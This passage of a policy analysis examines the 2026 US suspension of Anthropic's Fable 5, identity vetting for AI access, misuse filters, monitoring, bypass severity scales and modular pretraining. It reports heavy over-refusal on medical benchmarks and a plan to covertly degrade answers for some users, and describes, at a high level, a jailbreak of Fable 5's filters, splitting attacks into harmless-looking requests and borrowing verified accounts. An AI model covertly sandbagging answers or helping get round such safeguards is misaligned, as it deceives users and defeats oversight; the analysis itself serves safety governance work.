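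Time pressure explains the first evening better than the two weeks that followed. If Anthropic had only needed a few days to build a check, it could have reopened Fable 5 to verified Americans well before the end of June. It may have found that no check would work at that scale. It may also have expected the order to end too soon for a check to be worth building. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding, and six days later its head of international business said he was "very confident" that the models would return within days. The available evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

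A third possible explanation, that Anthropic shut down more than it had to as a protest to draw attention to the order, seems unlikely. Anthropic did publish its objections the same evening, and Greenberg Traurig observe that it disabled the models for everyone "rather than attempting to segment access by nationality". But the government had asked Anthropic that afternoon to take both models down, and the company had not done so. Disabling them for everyone gave the government what it had asked for, which makes it an odd form of protest. It would also have been expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

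The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office accepts Anthropic's explanation that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. S&P Global (2026) likewise attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of separating US from foreign users at scale. Both accounts probably rely on what Anthropic said, so neither is strong independent confirmation.

### How serious was the bypass?

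The government justified the controls by saying that someone had bypassed the filters separating Fable 5, a consumer product, from the full cyber abilities of Mythos, which it considered dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises the fullest public defence of the decision, given by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down, and that they imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level.

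Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened the company with export controls weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

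Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing new. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

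If these tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no additional help. But the tests do not show what else the technique might have unlocked, which was presumably the government's main worry. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos-class models. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked who does such evaluations, he cited CAISI. Unless the government publishes that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell how CAISI's reported praise is consistent with the order.

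Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the order's reversal, and that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to Defense One (2026), the signatories also asked the government to give companies time to fix problems before it acts. The signatories know the subject well, though many also represent the kind of user who had just lost a valuable tool.

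The order also had supporters outside the administration. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, told CBS News that he agreed with the government and wanted extensive evaluations before companies release such models. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the export lawyer's case that a cautious government stops the export first and judges the technical merits afterwards. Even some critics of the order thought Anthropic should have given way earlier. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that there was no jailbreak at all, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked.

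Stopping first is sensible when the possible harm is severe and a pause would cause little disruption. This pause caused a lot of disruption because it affected so many people who had nothing to do with the bypass. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

### Whether access counts as an export

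The order also depended on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that risk plausible for these models, but says that using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

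A more basic difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, and Congress has been considering a bill that would cover it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department could point to the risk of distillation from users' saved answers. The essay responds that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

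Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought its legal framework was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to use equipment for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed bypass. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

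Some critics suspected a different motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic's models. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the process was inadequate whatever the motive, because even a sound technical case needs a trusted, standard way to evaluate the evidence and choose a proportionate remedy. Kessler told the House committee that a letter of this kind did not require the review by other departments that a licence application receives. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, but added that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the models' spread.

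## Identity checks and vetting of users

Banks must find out who their customers are before opening an account, partly to make money laundering harder. This is called "know your customer", or KYC. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) recommended it for AI models used in biology, because a provider that knows its users can trace misuse to a specific person. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic required some form of KYC before giving anyone access to their less restricted models.

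Like any screen, a know-your-customer (KYC) check is useful only if honest users pass it much more often than attackers do. A provider is unsure who a user is, what they intend and how much harm the model would let them do. Different parts of the check address different uncertainties.

### The steps of a check

Take a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, who applies to Anthropic for fewer refusals.

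The tester first has to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* calls for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The selfie is a liveness test, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera and matches the photograph, so a stolen scan of a passport is not enough. These checks reduce uncertainty about who someone is, but not about whether they plan an attack. A passport also shows nationality, but that would not have been enough to sort users correctly under the June order, which exempted foreign citizens with permanent residency.

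The provider also needs to know that the person who passed the checks is the one using the account. OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to register a physical security key, a device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it. Someone who steals only the password can't log in, but the owner could still give someone else both the password and the key.

The next check is proof of an employer or affiliation. For offensive work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires independently verifiable evidence, such as a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. These requirements provide indirect evidence of intent, since few criminals would spend a year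 running a genuine testing company, though a state intelligence service might.

Approving users for a specific purpose addresses intent directly, but relies heavily on the applicant's word. Anthropic, for example, requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it can't easily verify this. Approving a narrow purpose also limits the harm if the provider misjudges the applicant. Someone approved to analyse malware does not automatically get help writing exploits.

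The facts a provider checks about a customer go out of date when employees leave or the company changes hands. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers must report any material change to their answers, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Setting a fixed expiry date for access would rely less on the customer's honesty. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes and found that six did not state how long access lasts.

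The last step is removing users who break the rules, which both companies reserve the right to do. What users do after approval is probably the best evidence of their intent. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme with the rules under which banks identify customers, learn what their normal activity looks like and watch the riskier ones more closely. Removal works only if the person can't return under another name, so it depends on the document check at the start.

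### The programmes in force

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. OpenAI also runs a vetted-access programme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models. Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over; organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
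| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Rosalind 5.5, for literature reviews, data analysis and planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations | Models for frontier biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals; organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
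| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

An independent researcher can get access to Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, but only for defensive tasks. The same researcher can get fewer refusals on several OpenAI models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, fewer refusals on that model require Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

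OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to qualified business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the original preview, asked for a government ID, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for university laboratories in the United States, for which the head of the lab applies. It also says that Discovery users face stricter monitoring than Research users, even though Research users have the stronger models. This makes sense if OpenAI has learned more about Research users from their additional review.

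The providers record both who the users are and what they do. Persona, a verification company, holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, whose staff can view them through Persona's system when needed, for example during an appeal. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires customers to let it keep their conversations to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic deletes retained conversations after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, and it logs each time a reviewer reads one. OpenAI's reviewers may ask about an applicant's organisation, security work and identity. Approval for Daybreak does not by itself exempt a customer from OpenAI's normal data retention.

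### Matching answers to credentials

These programmes approve a user for a broad range of work. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a more fine-grained system, in which experts would sort sensitive content into categories and set a check for each. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

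The system would classify the model's answer as the model produced it, then check whether the user had the right credential. If the user didn't, the system could refuse and tell them which check to complete. If it was unsure how to classify the answer, it could respond but keep a fuller log. This would make it harder to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, because each sensitive part would need a credential.

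Experts would have to split some harmful projects into steps and rate the knowledge needed for each. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, culturing it, purifying it and running special equipment. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. He also accepts that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that honest researchers need.

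Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one leading filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The burden would be very uneven, however, because most users would never notice the system, while a virologist might encounter it all day.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) draws more detailed boundaries, using 542 test questions written by fifteen specialists. Under its scheme, a model should answer 144 of them for anyone and another 149 only for verified researchers. The model should refuse even verified researchers on the other 249, which cover topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, because a single wrong decision could contribute to a catastrophe. The only possible exception is for biosecurity specialists who have passed further vetting and need to test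 what a model can still do.

An earlier proposal would have the provider remove virology and other risky biology from its main model's training data, then train a second version on that material and offer it to identified users through a separate service. Far fewer people would use this service, so staff could review its most suspicious requests. GPT-Rosalind is also a specialised model that biologists apply to use, but OpenAI's ordinary models still contain a lot of biological knowledge.

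The separate service relies on the assumption that an attacker needs many answers. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 requests and that monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is still 99.4%. But this helps only if being caught once ends the attempt. Someone who could open new accounts freely would lose about five of them while getting 100 answers, which wouldn't stop them. Even weak monitoring can therefore work well if the provider knows who its users are.

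### Borrowed accounts and unseen users

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their programmes in detail, but their programme pages give no counts of fraudulent applications, resold accounts or honest applicants refused by mistake. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate the pass rate or the leak rate.

The clearest admission of a failure is on OpenAI's help page, which says the company corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. The page doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what the error was. The error had probably let some people through without a complete check, since OpenAI responded by removing access and asking people to verify again.

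A verified account is also worth stealing or renting. OpenAI forbids members to share or sell access, but a contractual ban does little to deter someone already planning a crime. In the basic model's worked example, which had a pass rate of 90%, restriction was better than withdrawal as long as the leak rate stayed below 36%. Suppose an identity check stops 90% of attackers. If more than about 29% of those it stops can borrow or buy a verified account, the leak rate rises above 36% and the provider should withdraw the model.

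Security keys make remote sharing harder, and limits on users reduce how many people can gain access through one approval. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, organisations may add only people on the team named in the application. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Choosing customers by hand doesn't remove the problem either, as Anthropic found when it revoked one foreign organisation's access to Mythos before the June order.

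Verifying a business customer leaves another gap, because the provider may not know who uses that customer's product. OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when requests come through another company's platform. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also lists inconsistent customer verification among cloud and computing providers as a current weakness.

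OpenAI bars Daybreak from products that serve outside customers, though it has a separate partner programme for such work. Anthropic's rules depend on how much control the outside customer has over the model. A security firm can apply to have its own staff use the model and give clients the finished work. It can also apply to build a defensive product whose users never direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outside customers write their own prompts. These rules reduce the need to verify a firm's customers, because those customers can't direct the model.

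### When a check makes restriction worthwhile

The basic model's worked example has a million users and ten attackers. With a check that let through 90% of honest users and half of the attackers, restriction was worth −$70 million, so withdrawal was better.

Now suppose that everyone who gets past the filter must also pass an identity check. The table gives the value of restriction for different checks, assuming that passing the filter and passing the check are unrelated.

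| Honest users who pass the check | Attackers who pass the check | Value of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | −$70 million |
| 80% | 40% | +$44 million |
| 50% | 40% | −$10 million |
| 50% | 20% | +$40 million |
| 80% | 80% | −$56 million |

A check that stops 60% of attackers and 20% of honest users reduces the overall leak rate from 50% to 20% and makes restriction better than withdrawal. If the same check stops half of the honest users, perhaps because they lack the required documents or refuse to send them, withdrawal is better. The leak rate is just as low, but too little benefit remains to outweigh the harm. In this example, restriction is better only if honest users pass the check at least 1.4 times as often as attackers.

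In the last row, a check that lets through 80% of both groups reduces the total loss, so a provider that measures only harm may consider it successful. The loss falls only because the check shrinks a service that does more harm than good, and withdrawing the service would reduce the loss to zero.

People who fail a check can usually keep using the public model, so they lose only the difference between the two versions. Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement if the provider requires it only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users who decline lose nothing they had before. The safety case for verification is weaker, because some attackers will pass the check and get answers that nobody could get before. Answering these requests is worthwhile only if the people who pass would do more good than harm with the answers. Adding a check to something already open is harder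 to justify, because it takes something away from honest users. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic first offered vetting to people whose work the companies' safeguards were interrupting.

### Who is left out

Many honest users fail checks for reasons unrelated to risk. A security researcher describes one such case in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher had passed Anthropic's vetting immediately and Persona's identity check for OpenAI, but OpenAI still refused access, and its support staff said they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but according to OpenAI's help page, support staff can neither override a decision nor explain the checks behind it. A detailed explanation would teach attackers how to pass, but without one, honest applicants have to guess what to correct.

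*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria. In April, OpenAI similarly promised clear, objective criteria and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Publishing what evidence counts, as Anthropic does for its Red Team tier, seems a reasonable compromise, because applicants can prepare without learning how the company detects fraud.

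Independent researchers have particular difficulty because affiliation is convenient evidence for vetting. In Lavinda's study, eight or nine of the ten academic programmes did not clearly explain how someone without an institution could both win access and use it, though this figure includes unclear cases. Anthropic's Defense Access partly addresses this problem, since it accepts lone maintainers of open-source software and aims to reply within two days. Its Red Team tier is closed to them and has a two-week target, which high demand has pushed back. Delay matters in security work because a team in the middle of an attack, like Hugging Face's, would need to have applied beforehand.

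Providers can refuse foreign researchers access regardless of their record. Daybreak is not available in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment among the possible reasons for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. A capability could leak this way, but an honest laboratory can do little about its country's laws. Wybitul's certificates would raise a similar problem where no equivalent exists, and he suggests manual approval in the meantime.

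Even having to photograph an ID can be a barrier. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people using government identity checks, describes a participant who relied on AI to confirm that he had photographed his ID correctly. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form, but it doesn't accept a scan or photocopy instead.

### Privacy and anonymous proof

Linking passports to a record of people's questions creates a surveillance risk, as Wybitul acknowledges. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared Anthropic would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says that it does not train models on the data and asks for no more than it needs. Persona holds the images, which keeps them off Anthropic's own systems, but thieves and courts may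 still seek them.

Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident examining spyware that may have come from their own government. Toh and Jain would allow anonymous use of the least capable models and require identification as capability rises. This keeps most ordinary use anonymous, but the dissident may need one of the stronger models.

Cryptography can partly protect users' privacy during vetting. A university could give a researcher a digitally signed credential stating that they hold a biosafety certificate. The researcher's phone would then produce a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing the researcher's name. The provider could check the proof using the university's public key, a published number used to verify its signatures. The credential could also be used to generate a fixed pseudonym for each provider, so that a banned user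 could not return with the same credential.

The provider would learn only what it needed to know about the user's qualification. It would still not know the user's intent, and the user might lend the credential to someone else unless it was tied to a device. The provider also could no longer trace an attack to a named person, and such tracing is one of the main reasons for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The university could keep the name and disclose it under a court order, but that would bring back some of the surveillance risk.

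Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences for identity checks, even though some can already prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, without showing the rest of the document.

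## Filters, monitoring and reduced versions of a model

Fable 5's main safeguards depend on what users ask for, not on who they are, so someone who refuses to photograph a passport can still use it. A provider can filter requests and answers, search past conversations for signs of misuse, or remove a dangerous ability from the model. With these controls, the provider needs to know less about each user but has to be good at recognising dangerous requests.

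### One request through Fable 5

Suppose the maintainer who wants to "find vulnerabilities in my code" had sent that request to Fable 5 in June. A classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the model, would have checked it for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic says its classifiers blocked clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous ones that might be defensive, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 would therefore have answered in place of Fable 5, and the maintainer would have seen a notice of the switch.

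The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only answers that were unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

When a provider tells users that a filter has acted on their request, honest users can rephrase it or apply for vetted access, but attackers also learn which attempts failed. At launch, Anthropic made an exception to giving this notice for people using Fable 5 to develop competing models. According to Willison (2026), it planned to make the model less effective for them without telling them, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user caught by mistake would get a deliberately worse answer and have no reason to distrust it.

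Filters that go by content are harder to fool with a cover story. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two requests for identical actions, which included copying credentials and deleting logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, purely because the introductions differed. Linder and colleagues would instead rate each request on five properties:

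- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much it would help a defender
- how often honest users ask for such a thing

Scanning code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes much more, and finding targets and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack.

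An attacker can still split the work into requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues accept that a filter cannot catch this if it judges one request at a time. To help detect such attacks, Anthropic keeps requests to all Mythos-class models, and the replies, for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends this rule to use through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to businesses that were previously exempt. Automated systems then look for patterns across many requests, such as an espionage or extortion campaign. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it.

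### What the filters cost honest users

At launch, Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and almost all of those sessions were probably harmless. If a million users had one session each and ten of them were attackers, as in the basic model's example, a 5% rate would flag 50,000 people. Even if the filters caught all ten attackers, only one in 5,000 flagged people would be an attacker. This is a good reason to pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of closing the user's account.

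An average over all sessions also hides much larger effects in particular fields. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filter stopped all of them, the average would rise by only two percentage points, but biologists could not use the model for their work.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 and three other models on questions from eight medical benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. On the text benchmarks, none of the other models refused more than 0.4%.

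One of the six, MedQA, uses questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Fable 5 refused 222 of its 1,273 questions, mostly on basic science, but got 96.6% of the rest right. It also refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of patients with rare diseases. Rewording the request in neutral terms recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases.

Okonkwo and colleagues found the refusals hard to reconcile with the biology filter that Anthropic had described. But the launch post warned that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first. It is more surprising that the API never reported an answer from Opus 4.8, even though the researchers logged 1,945 refusals. Their connection may have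 worked like the mode Anthropic used for some of its own tests, which blocks answers without passing the request to another model. A user in that position gets no answer, which is a much greater loss than getting a slightly weaker one.

Exam questions don't reliably show how often doctors encountered the filter, but they show that it was far too broad. In August, Anthropic retrained it on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

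The cybersecurity filter became stricter before it became more lenient. Anthropic says the version it introduced in July blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic admits that this version also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

In September, the company released Fable 5.1 and let it look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The maintainer could now get an answer from the stronger model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from allowing more kinds of requests, so it does not show that the classifier became that much better at telling attackers from defenders.

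Checking requests in two stages may reduce false alarms without a change in the rules, because the second check can clear honest users whom the first flagged by mistake. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes such a system in Claude Opus 5, where a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check. Cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. But if a request has to fail both checks before the system blocks it, an attacker needs to get past only one of them.

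### Narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic sorts bypasses by how much they unblock. A minor bypass unblocks only requests within the safety margin, a narrow harmful bypass unblocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal bypass unblocks a whole class of dangerous tasks.

Whether a bypass is narrow or universal affects whether the provider should withdraw the model. In the basic model's worked example, restriction and withdrawal broke even at a leak rate of 36%. Suppose that a filter normally leaks 10%, and that a narrow bypass unblocks a task responsible for 5% of the harm the filter had been stopping. The leak rate rises to 14.5%, which is still below 36%, so the provider should keep the model running even if it never repairs the flaw. Six bypasses of this size open at once, each for a different task, would raise the leak rate to 37%, just above the break-even rate. A universal bypass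 raises it to nearly 100%, so the provider has to close the bypass quickly or withdraw the model.

Anthropic makes a similar case against the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It argues that every provider's safeguards have narrow bypasses, so if the government recalled models because of them, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This argument is convincing only if the bypass really is narrow, and in June the industry had no agreed way to judge that.

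Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on how much it lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would make disputes like the one in June easier to settle, though a government may not want to rely on scores from companies that sell the models.

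No tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the time it returned in July, despite over 1,000 hours of testing and Anthropic's offer to pay outside researchers for any they found. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 did not comply with any of the requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal bypass during brief testing.

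A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal bypass provides limited reassurance. If attackers were exactly as skilled as the testers, that result would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one universal bypass for every 330 hours of effort. A thousand attackers could put in that much work in 20 minutes. Anthropic says that all testing before the launch, including by governments and its own staff, came to thousands of hours. This improves the estimate, but a large group of attackers could still match that effort quickly. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass.

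### Limiting how long a bypass works

Anthropic does not expect its filters to be perfect, so it tries to make universal bypasses very hard to develop and to shut them down soon after someone uses them. Monitoring helps with the second aim, because a later search through stored conversations may find harmful answers that the classifier missed. The provider can then ban the accounts involved and train the classifier on what they did.

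Closing bypasses quickly matters more here than preventing every one. The provider in the worked example could tolerate universal bypasses for about 15 weeks a year. Anthropic announced its new filter for Amazon's technique three weeks after Fable 5's launch. If each universal bypass took three weeks to close while the model stayed in service, the provider could tolerate five a year. If one appeared every month, the provider would have to close each within about nine days. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures for the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms them, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

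Monitoring works best against long operations that need the model at every stage, and worst against someone who needs a single answer.

Requiring data retention also drives some honest customers away. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models because of the 30-day retention rule, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. In the basic model, such a bank is a legitimate user whom the screen turns away, even though no classifier flagged it.

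Anthropic gave way in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. OpenAI had announced a comparable system in August. Oversight now relies heavily on the customer, which may be slow to report its own employees.

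The new system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn, and until then eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. Some of the misuse that had led Anthropic to adopt the rule involved stolen business credentials, and Willing reports that the company considered such cases difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Anyone using credentials stolen from an exempt customer would still have faced the classifiers, but Anthropic would have had no stored conversations to search later.

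### Taking the ability out of the model

Filters and monitoring leave the dangerous ability inside the model, so someone who bypasses them can still use it. A provider could instead train separate versions for the public, virologists and security teams, but that would be enormously expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all of these versions from one training run.

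A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the weights in each layer sit in a block that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is then

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x),

where x is the input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the provider switches that module on and 0 if it switches it off.

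When the model trains on virology papers, it uses both its shared core and its virology module to make predictions. Training then always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it. The provider can later switch the virology module off for the public and on for approved laboratories. One trained model with four modules can run in 16 combinations.

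The researchers measured success by how well a model predicts text on a subject, compared with a standard model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through its training. An ideal reduced version would score 1 on every subject it should keep and 0 on those it should lack.

The first test of GRAM used children's stories and treated four topics as sensitive. With a topic's module on, the model averaged 0.95 on that topic, almost the same as separate models trained without the other three topics (0.96). In one example, it scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. Such scores stay well above 0 because a model can predict much of any story from its general knowledge of language.

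The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM performed about as well as five separately trained models, with a fifth of the computing. A small amount of further training mostly restored the missing knowledge in models made to "unlearn" a subject after training, but GRAM resisted this about as well as the separate models did. GRAM also worked better than the separate models when labels were incomplete. When half of the training data had no label, it scored 0.60 on subjects it should lack, compared with 0.85 for the separate models, which had trained on the unlabelled papers as ordinary text.

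The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to a model trained without the sensitive data at every size, and larger models lacked more of the removed knowledge. This is the most encouraging result, because a method that worked only on small models would be useless to a provider. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score on retained knowledge at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend. A simpler method, which adds small adapters to a finished core model, did about as well across all seven sizes. GRAM did better than this method when several subjects were switched on together or labels were missing.

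Nobody has shown that GRAM works on a frontier model, which is far larger than the models tested and goes through extensive further training to follow instructions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that this later training might erode the separation. The tests also measured how well models predict text, which is only an indirect measure of their ability to carry out an attack.

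The hardest problem is that abilities overlap. GRAM depends on knowing which training material produces a dangerous skill. A skill that emerges without specific training, like the Mythos-class models' skill with virus shells, could stay in the core. Opus 5 may be another example. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training but still runs a filter on cybersecurity requests.

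If GRAM did work at that scale, no universal bypass could unlock an ability confined to a module, because no prompt can switch the module on. But GRAM would be less flexible than a filter. Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity classifier within weeks, whereas a provider that had put the wrong material in a module might have to retrain the model. Honest users without approval would also lose the model's help with the whole subject, including the harmless questions that a good filter lets through.

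### Withholding new models until the filters improve

Frontier models still depend on filters, and in November 2026 Anthropic decided that its own were not good enough for its next releases. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the pause will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. It did not cover Fable 5.2, which the company had released three weeks earlier.

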